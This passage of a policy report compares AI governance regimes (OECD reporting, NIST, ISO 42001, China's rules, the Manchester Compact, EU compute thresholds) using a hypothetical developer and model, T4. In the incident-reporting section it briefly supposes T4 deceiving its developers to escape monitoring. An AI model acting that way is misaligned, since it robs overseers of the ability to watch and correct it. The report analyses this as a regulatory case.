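Twelve frameworks in ten months is still quick compared with legislation, since the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The commitments also gave legislators a model. The thresholds, internal governance and published framework all reappear in SB 53, and the EU Code's risk tiers serve much the same purpose as the Seoul thresholds. But the eight companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and a voluntary scheme does little to constrain the companies least inclined to take part.

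### The G7 code and OECD reporting

The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks begun under Japan's presidency, and contains eleven actions. Most have counterparts in the EU Code, including testing before release, watching for misuse afterwards, sharing information about incidents and securing model weights. Others cover broader goals, such as helping users identify AI-generated content, protecting personal data and intellectual property, and directing some effort to problems like climate change and global health.

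At first nobody collected evidence of what companies did under this code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a questionnaire covering seven subjects, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management. Companies answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their responses. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Chatham House said the number of companies reporting was growing.

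Every company answers the same questions in the OECD's questionnaire, so readers can easily compare, for example, how two companies use outside testers. This is an advantage over California, where each developer organises its framework as it likes. The OECD does not verify or score the answers.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can adopt it, including a bank that only buys in a chatbot. The framework divides the work into four functions. For Tarnfield and T4, they would look roughly like this:

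- **Govern:** the board decides who is responsible for risk and who can stop a release.
- **Map:** staff write down who will use T4, for what, and who could be harmed.
- **Measure:** evaluators test T4 and track how its risks change over time.
- **Manage:** executives rank the risks, decide what to do about each, and plan how to respond to failures.

The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. Tarnfield could carry out all four functions conscientiously and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

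In July 2024 NIST published a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. The profile lists 12 risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, invented facts, harmful bias, environmental damage and faults in components from other companies. It suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. Its list of risks is broader than California's and overlaps heavily with the longer list in the EU Code.

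Such voluntary guidance can later gain legal force. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that find their own violations through internal review and substantially follow the NIST profile. Guidance can also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. An agency under political direction can rewrite its guidance more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, which complicates supporters' frequent praise of standards as the work of technical experts.

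### The ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews by which an organisation controls its AI work. An organisation that adopts the standard must assess risks, including effects on individuals and society, and decide how to treat them. It must compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

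Outside auditors can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, as they did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management system, not the model. An auditor at Tarnfield would check that the company has a procedure for judging T4's hacking ability and that staff follow it, but would not decide whether 13 breached networks out of 50 is too many.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, contains only guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO's general risk-management method to AI, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. This definition covers the loss of customers as well as injuries to members of the public. The AI Act instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is one reason European standards bodies are writing their own standards for the Act. Signatories to the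 EU Code may still be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the Code's provisions.

### China's binding rules and voluntary framework

China uses both approaches, for different risks. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal products. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, and ensure that their output complies with Chinese law and "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

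A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, sets the pass marks for that assessment. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. The EU, American and South Korean rules contain no such figures. China can set them partly because it is testing for forbidden content, which an assessor can recognise by reading the answer. A model's ability to help with a biological attack is much harder to score.

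China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework covers defects in models and data, misuse, and wider effects on society, and the revised version gives more attention to the loss of human control. It recommends technical measures for each risk and suggests grading risks by the setting, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. It resembles the NIST framework more than the EU Code, because it does not require a company to set thresholds that would stop a release. China therefore deals with catastrophic risk mainly through guidance, although it controls the content that models generate mainly by law.

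### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no law on general-purpose models. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models with their developers' consent. The Code's chairs cited the institute as an example for Brussels because it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it had no regulation to enforce. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

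On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
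- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

So far these are aims, with no thresholds, deadlines or signatories. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. California and the EU already have something close to the second and third guardrails, so the compact would contribute mainly by bringing in countries that have no such rules, including China.

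The same announcement promised binding rules for potential victims of AI-enabled attacks. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, providers of essential services such as water and energy would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If criminals used T4 to break into a British water company, the company would have to report the attack, but no British AI law would require Tarnfield to report anything.

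The EU also wants a global agreement, although it already has a law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN, in part because incidents such as the Hugging Face hack cross borders. Several civil society groups have asked EU leaders to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI and to enforce the AI Act in full.

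### How far one framework can serve every regime

The EU's drafters had other countries' approaches in view when they chose the four risks that every signatory must assess, according to the text in Zacherl's online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025). The resulting overlap with other regimes is large but incomplete:

| | Risks covered | Acceptable level of risk | External evaluation | Publication | Incident reports | Penalties |
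|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code** | Four specified risks, plus others the company identifies | Company sets and justifies it | Required, with two exceptions | Summaries, where necessary; full documents go to the AI Office | First report within 2 to 15 days | None for breaking the Code itself; fines under the Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| **SB 53 (California)** | Catastrophic risk from weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, and loss of control | Company sets thresholds | Company describes its use of outsiders | Framework and transparency reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
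| **RAISE Act (New York, from 2027)** | Same as California | Company sets thresholds | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours for most incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **South Korea, Article 32** | Risks throughout the system's life | None set in the article | Not required by the article | Not required; results go to the ministry | Company must monitor and respond to incidents | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order |
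| **Seoul commitments** | Severe risks the company identifies | Company sets thresholds | Company considers outside results as appropriate | Framework and progress, with exceptions | No set duty | None |
| **NIST framework** | Broad; 12 risks in the generative AI profile | Organisation sets its own tolerance | Independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system | Not required | Suggested, with no deadline | None |

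Suppose the laws of the EU, California, New York and South Korea all apply to Tarnfield and T4. The company could write most of its risk-management documentation once. It would use the broadest list of risks and the strictest version of each step, which usually means the EU Code, and arrange the result under NIST's four functions if American customers preferred that. An established developer would already have much of the material. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's safety and security measures with what companies were already doing.

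A shared framework is possible largely because none of these regimes sets an acceptable level of risk. Tarnfield can therefore use its three tiers for cyber offence in every version. If one regulator ruled that no model may break into more than ten of the 50 networks, T4 would be unlawful there but acceptable everywhere else. Tarnfield would then need either a separate model for that jurisdiction or a lower threshold worldwide.

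The same words also have different legal effects, because California can fine a company for departing from its own framework. If Tarnfield published its EU framework there unchanged, failing to follow the chapter on manipulation might expose it to a penalty over a risk that SB 53 doesn't cover. A cautious company will keep a narrower document for California, and Anthropic already maintains its SB 53 framework separately from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Office also gets an unredacted framework, while Californians may get one with trade secrets removed.

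Incident reporting is the hardest part to combine. If someone steals model weights but nobody has used them yet, Tarnfield must report the theft in the EU but not in California. If T4 deceives its developers to escape monitoring, Tarnfield may have to report it in California but not in the EU, because the EU Code may not require a report unless one of its listed harms follows. Tarnfield can use one team to investigate, but that team has to apply each definition separately and track several deadlines.

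Following the less binding instruments doesn't satisfy the more binding ones. A company could adopt the whole NIST framework without hiring an outside evaluator or sending the AI Office a model report. Using a shared framework also doesn't merge a company's liability under different laws. *Global AI Governance Overview* compares more than 40 regulatory documents and finds that many requirements overlap but enforcement is fragmented, so a single decision can break several laws and bring a penalty under each.

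## The case that the duties cover too few kinds of harm

Some critics support duties on developers but object that the short lists of risks in the American laws and the EU Code do little for a person who loses a job because a model is biased, or whose photograph a model turns into pornography. Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make the fullest version of this argument in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*.

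### From banks to models

The argument starts with finance, where a risk is systemic if one institution's failure can spread and threaten the whole system. After the 2008 crisis, EU law defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The first shock can come from inside the system or outside it. Carey, by contrast, treats financial systemic risk as purely internal, which makes the AI Act's use of the term look like a bigger departure from the financial meaning.

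From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues derive four criteria:

- **Scale:** the harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage can exceed the sum of the individual injuries, as when people stop trusting any source of news.
- **Irreversibility:** the harm may be impossible to undo.
- **Complexity:** connected parts pass a failure along in ways that nobody can fully predict.

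None of these depends on how advanced a model is, so an old model in wide use could meet all four.

They also distinguish four levels at which such failures arise. At the first level, many products depend on a single model, so its bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the second, several models fail together because they learned from similar data. Trading firms that use them might all sell at the same time and deepen a market fall. The third level involves models built into large platforms. For example, xAI's model Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on X, where users could spread them immediately. At the fourth, institutions such as police forces use models in their decisions. Software that learns from biased records can keep sending patrols to the same districts.

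Article 55 fits the first level best, because each provider is responsible for its own model. Although the Code tells companies to consider interactions with other models, Tarnfield can't easily find out whether its rivals' models share a weakness with T4.

### The AI Act beside the Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms. That law lists risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess at least once a year, but it doesn't define the term.

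| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Risks covered | Illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; gender-based violence, public health, children and well-being | Any risk that meets the Act's definition |
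| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced technology? | No | Yes |
| Must it affect the EU market? | No | Yes |
| How the harm spreads | Among users | From the model into products built on it |

Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act (DSA) identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, a model can drop out of the definition when a better one appears, even if it has the same users and does the same harm. They call this the "moving target problem". Under the DSA, a platform keeps its duties as long as it has enough users. They also object to the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk affect the EU market, which suits bank failures better than attacks on people's dignity. They would prefer to delete the requirement, but if it stays, they would interpret "market" to include the rights that EU law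 protects within it.

In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) presents the AI Act and the DSA as more alike. Both laws rest on the EU's power to remove obstacles to the internal market, so the AI Act's reference to the market may make no practical difference. The AI Act also covers harm to "society as a whole", which is almost as open-ended as the DSA's list. Palumbo is more convincing about the market, since the Commission already counts damage to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. But the AI Act's link to advanced capabilities is a real restriction that the DSA lacks.

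The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a company builds a model into a large platform. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a company managing its risks under the DSA has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the company examines how the model and the platform make each other more dangerous. For example, a biased answer does far more damage once a recommendation algorithm has shown it to millions of people.

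### Discrimination under three tests

Suppose recruiters across Europe use assistants built on T4, and T4 gives slightly lower marks to applicants who write in a minority dialect.

The DSA expressly covers discrimination, but only on the largest platforms and search engines. A large jobs site that used T4 to rank applicants would have to assess the problem, but Tarnfield would not, because it only sells access to the model.

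To count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, discrimination must first be specific to advanced capabilities. A strict reading would exclude it, because older models discriminate too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a very open rule that only requires an advanced model to have the relevant ability, even if older models share it. But they think the law requires the risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

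The evidence on whether bias grows with model size is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, while one study found that hidden bias grew with size in the Llama and GPT families. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), cites research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

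Hacker and colleagues add that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. They also find an effect on the market, because biased hiring keeps workers out of jobs that suit them and biased credit scoring keeps people from borrowing. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act.

Their point about wide use is the weaker part of the argument. The definition treats a model's reach separately from its capabilities, and an old model with as many users could do similar harm. The findings on hidden bias are better evidence because they connect the harm to something that changes as models grow. But the results vary by model and setting, so Tarnfield would have to test T4 before it could rule the risk in or out.

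Discrimination passes their own test much more easily, although a single unfair ranking would not qualify. T4 would affect a large share of the dialect's speakers, and the group as a whole would fall behind in work, housing and credit. Correcting the model later would not restore the careers people had already lost. Other products built on T4 would inherit the bias and might make it worse.

The Act's duties are less likely to cover invented facts, or "hallucinations", than discrimination. Better models tend to invent fewer facts, so the risk is hardly specific to them. The Act might still cover it if advanced models make their errors more believable, but Hacker and colleagues call this "a narrow road". However, a model that errs half as often but has ten times as many users still produces five times as many false answers.

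### How the Code ended in a compromise

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its systemic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of optional risks. That list also included risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, according to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. The drafters held that other parts of the AI Act and other laws dealt with such risks better.

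Legislators who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the negotiations (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the change. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen from civil society groups, objected in particular to weaker protection for children.

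The critics had good legal arguments. Recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks, in wording that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace to the G7 code of conduct. CDT pointed out that Article 55 makes companies report serious breaches of fundamental rights law, so it would be odd if they never had to assess the risk of such breaches beforehand. The Commission can also write its own specifications if technical standards neglect fundamental rights.

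The final Code, as reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, met some of the critics' demands. Every signatory must consider five broad types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The listed examples include discrimination, privacy and abusive images. A company must fully analyse any risk it identifies as systemic and set criteria for accepting it, whereas the third draft required risk tiers only for risks on the main list.

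But only four named risks always get that full assessment. Tarnfield has to consider discrimination but can drop it, as it dropped T4's electricity use, if it concludes the risk is not specific to T4's advanced abilities. Of the four risks, only harmful manipulation has a description that mentions fundamental rights, including the exploitation of people because of a protected characteristic.

Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the European Parliament's working group on the Act, called the result a "compromise" and a "first level of protection", as Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports. They acknowledged the lobbying but thought the Code still struck a balance, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. Hacker and colleagues still see a significant gap, because nobody can be sure that companies will take the other risks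 seriously. The chairs of the safety chapter, by contrast, wanted a clearer limit and asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

### Who decides what counts

Carey's objection that "systemic risk" stands in for uncertainty is more fundamental than objections to which risks the Act covers. Carey compares the Act with EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets. Those rules were meant to spare small fish, but scientists later questioned whether large fish should be caught, because removing them damaged the breeding stock. The science behind the AI Act is even less settled, and the Act makes that uncertainty a permanent part of the law.

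Carey expects companies to fill the category with risks they can measure by technical means. Tarnfield can count the networks T4 breaks into, but it can't count damage to democracy in the same way. Carey cites the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights as an example. The final Code requires companies to search for risks to fundamental rights, which weakens the example, though companies still make the first judgement about those risks.

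Carey also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. A chatbot built on a systemic-risk model may be subject to only light duties, even though people encounter the harm when they use the chatbot. But extending the duties to every firm that builds on a model could overwhelm small companies and make it harder to tell who is responsible.

Palumbo calls the power that both laws give companies "quasi-regulatory". A platform that removes lawful but misleading posts before an election is weighing free speech against the health of public debate, a choice that normally belongs to public authorities. Researchers have no agreed theory of how digital technology damages social systems. They also disagree about whether a systemic risk to rights means many individual violations or damage to the conditions people need to exercise their rights.

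Some of the harms that critics want to add to the compulsory list have no settled definition. If the Code added harm to democratic processes, Tarnfield would have to decide what a healthy democracy looks like, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Discrimination is a better candidate because legislators and courts have already defined it in law.

### How far other laws fill the gap

The drafters' reply that other laws already cover these harms is strongest where a company uses AI for an important decision. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act's high-risk rules cover software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. EU equality law also forbids employers to discriminate, whatever software they use. The supplier of a hiring tool knows the jobs and the applicants, so it can test for unfair rankings better than Tarnfield can.

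But the high-risk rules for such tools won't apply until December 2027, and many chatbots fall outside them. CDT argues that even where the rules apply, a supplier's duty may not extend to a bias in the underlying model, because the supplier can't reasonably remove it. The Act requires only public authorities and some private users to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

CDT finds gaps in the other laws as well. Data protection law applies to a model only if the model contains personal data, which regulators decide case by case. The DSA doesn't reach a model that no large platform uses. The Digital Markets Act, which the drafters also cited, limits the market power of the biggest technology companies but imposes no duty to assess fundamental rights. To address sexual images, two European Parliament committees backed a new ban on "nudifier" systems in March 2026 as part of a position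 they adopted by 101 votes to 9, according to the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

### Focus and superficial assessments

Defenders of the short list also appeal to proportionality, the principle that the burden of a rule should match the size of the risk. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so the time they spend on minor risks leaves less for biological ones. If anyone can get the same biased answers from an old model that is free to download, restricting T4 will achieve little. This is a good reason to leave out harms that advanced models don't make worse.

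It is a poor reason to leave out a harm that does grow with the model. The Code already lets companies match the depth of an assessment to the risk, so Tarnfield could run a modest test for hidden bias and go further only if it found some. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may exempt smaller companies or less capable models to save costs, but they want those limits stated separately from the definition of harm.

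Setting an acceptable level of bias would still be hard. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical threshold for bias, even for high-risk systems. The Code makes the task slightly easier by allowing criteria other than risk tiers.

A duty to assess everything may also produce long reports with little in them. The first reports under the DSA give some support to this worry. An early analysis of them, cited by CDT, warned that platforms had focused on what users post and neglected risks from their own design and algorithms. A platform can therefore cover every heading on the list and still avoid the questions most awkward for its business.

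A short list has a similar weakness, because Tarnfield could dismiss discrimination in a sentence. CDT complained that the third draft did not require outside assessors to look for risks the company had missed, and the final Code also ties outside testing to the risks a company has identified. One remedy would be to require companies to run a basic test and publish an explanation before dropping any of the Code's listed examples. That would add far less work than a full assessment of each example, and outsiders could challenge the explanation.

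## Which models should be covered

Only the developers of covered models have to assess risks. Nobody can examine every model in depth, so each regime needs an easy way to identify the ones that warrant it. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all start from the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that this was the most suitable measure then available because it rises with a model's abilities and risks, a company can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

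### How the EU classifies a model

A provider first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's indicative test, a model probably is if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The Commission calculated totals between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ for eight models of about that size. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, it had originally proposed a threshold of 10²² but decided that some of its early examples were research models that the Act was never meant to cover. Because the test is only indicative, an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still be general-purpose, while a narrow model above it is not.

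Article 51 of the AI Act, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, sets out two ways for a model to enter the upper tier. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

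A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers reserve their chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run and to notify it then. A company whose plans grow during training, as Tarnfield's did with T4, has two weeks from when it can foresee crossing the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a company that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ may actually have passed the threshold.

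The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores well below those of the leading models. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Tarnfield couldn't argue that T4's filters make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end if it agrees, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Rebuttal should get easier for models just above the threshold as the best models improve, since the bar for "high-impact" rises with them.

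For a model below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It then applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, types of input and output, and number of users. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind agents.

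The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to submit a required notification, and can fine the provider. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

### Working out the total

Developers usually estimate training computation with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

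A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust its parameters, which gives the six in the formula. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model therefore counts as general-purpose but falls below the systemic-risk threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of data takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its provider must notify the Commission.

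A company can also count operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Suppose the larger model's developer ran 16,000 chips for 65 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and reached 40 percent of the peak. The answer is again 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The formula covers only the final training text, but the Act's total includes other computation meant to improve the model before deployment. Suppose the larger model generated 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens, and the company kept that text private. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²), or 4 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is now 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Any text the company generated and discarded would count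 too. The guidelines exempt the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, so if the company published the text, it could leave out the 4 × 10²⁴ and fall back below the threshold. They also exempt safety testing and failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned.

### Companies that modify a model

Many European firms adapt an existing model instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson told the technology site The Stack that a firm making a small change should not have to meet all the obligations. The guidelines therefore treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

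For the 400-billion-parameter model, the one-third limit is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the medical supplier trained that model further on a billion tokens of patient notes, it would use 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of the limit, and would remain the provider of a system only. A modifier that passed the limit would take on the Article 55 duties for its version, because the Commission presumes that a heavily modified systemic-risk model also has systemic risk. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model.

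Bird & Bird explain that the Commission first proposed the same fixed limit for everyone, a third of the threshold for being general-purpose. That threshold was then 10²², so the supplier would have become a provider after training on about 1.4 billion tokens. The relative limit is fairer, since training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation.

The one-third compute threshold is a poor guide to danger. Training away a model's refusals takes very little computation, so a person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and republishes it will almost never use a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, because the threshold is only an indication of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. But the Commission offers no other test, and it acknowledges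 that few modifications reach the threshold today. One of six studies for its science service, the Joint Research Centre, looks instead at changes in a model's behaviour (European Commission, 2025).

A firm can also become a model's provider without training anything. If an overseas developer clearly rules out use in the EU, but a firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the firm would have to evaluate and secure it despite having had no part in making it.

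### The higher thresholds elsewhere

California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations, so none of them covers the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵. California and New York also reserve most duties for companies with revenues above $500 million, and South Korea adds other criteria.

| Developer | EU | California, and New York from 2027 | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
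| Large company with a model above 10²⁶ | Upper-tier duties | Full duties | Covered if the system meets the other criteria |
| Start-up with a model above 10²⁶ but little revenue | Upper-tier duties | Lighter duties | Covered if the system meets the other criteria |
| Company whose largest model is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Upper-tier duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | None | None |
| Company whose only model is below 10²⁵ but has many users or unusual abilities | Upper-tier duties only if the Commission designates the model | None | None |

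The higher threshold means the American laws apply mainly to the richest developers. A well-funded start-up could train a model as capable as any of theirs and face few duties in California, but it would have to meet Article 55 in full if it sold the model in Europe.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but labels the figure speculative and puts the true number probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. California's threshold falls within that range. Anthropic knows the actual figure, and a regulator could demand it. Heim and Koessler's point about verification therefore holds for officials with access to a company's records, but much less for the public.

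### What the number misses

Even an exact total can be misleading, because developers have several ways to make a model more capable without adding much to it.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The compute this uses counts towards the total, but a modest amount can improve coding or hacking far more than the same amount of ordinary training would. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts, so a company that relies on it alone will understate its total.

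In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines don't count the larger model's training toward the small model's compute. A model distilled from the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model could therefore gain much of its ability and stay below 10²⁵.

*Computation at the time of use* doesn't count toward the training total. When Tarnfield let several copies of T4 work on one task, the number of simulated networks T4 could break into rose from 13 to 17, but its training total need not have changed.

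*Efficiency gains* affect every model. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's research, the efficiency of training methods doubles every 6 to 12 months. At that rate, methods would become 8 to 64 times more efficient over three years, and a level of ability that once took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take between about 1.6 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴.

If the law is meant to catch models that pose a particular danger, such as giving useful help with a pathogen, this is a reason to lower the threshold. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. By the same account, training computation has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010, so a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models would have to rise. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and much of the argument over whether 10²⁵ is too high or too low is about which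 purpose it should serve.

Some critics doubt that computation tracks risk. The AI developer Cohere, which has an interest in the answer, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more computation does not necessarily mean more risk. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker and colleagues worry that the threshold may overlook small systems embedded in critical infrastructure while covering huge models that few people use. Computation is probably a fair guide to risk when comparing two ordinary language models trained in the same year, but it is a much weaker one across different years, training methods or kinds of model.

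### Attempts to revise the threshold

The 10²⁵ threshold no longer covers only a handful of models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above it, according to Longterm Wiki. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months, so the total is almost certainly much higher now. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10²⁶ would also grow, from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, which could make that threshold hard to use as a regulatory line.

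Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

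The Joint Research Centre's six studies followed in October 2025. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The studies are outside advice and don't bind the Commission.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi noted that the Commission had still not committed to an update two months later. The threshold in the Act remains 10²⁵. Delay gives companies a stable rule to plan around, but it also extends the duties to more models that are no longer near the frontier. Their providers must either meet the duties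 or argue for exceptions case by case.

### A protein model outside the Act

Changing the 10²⁵ threshold would not be enough to cover specialised models. For example, ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Researchers can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for free. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

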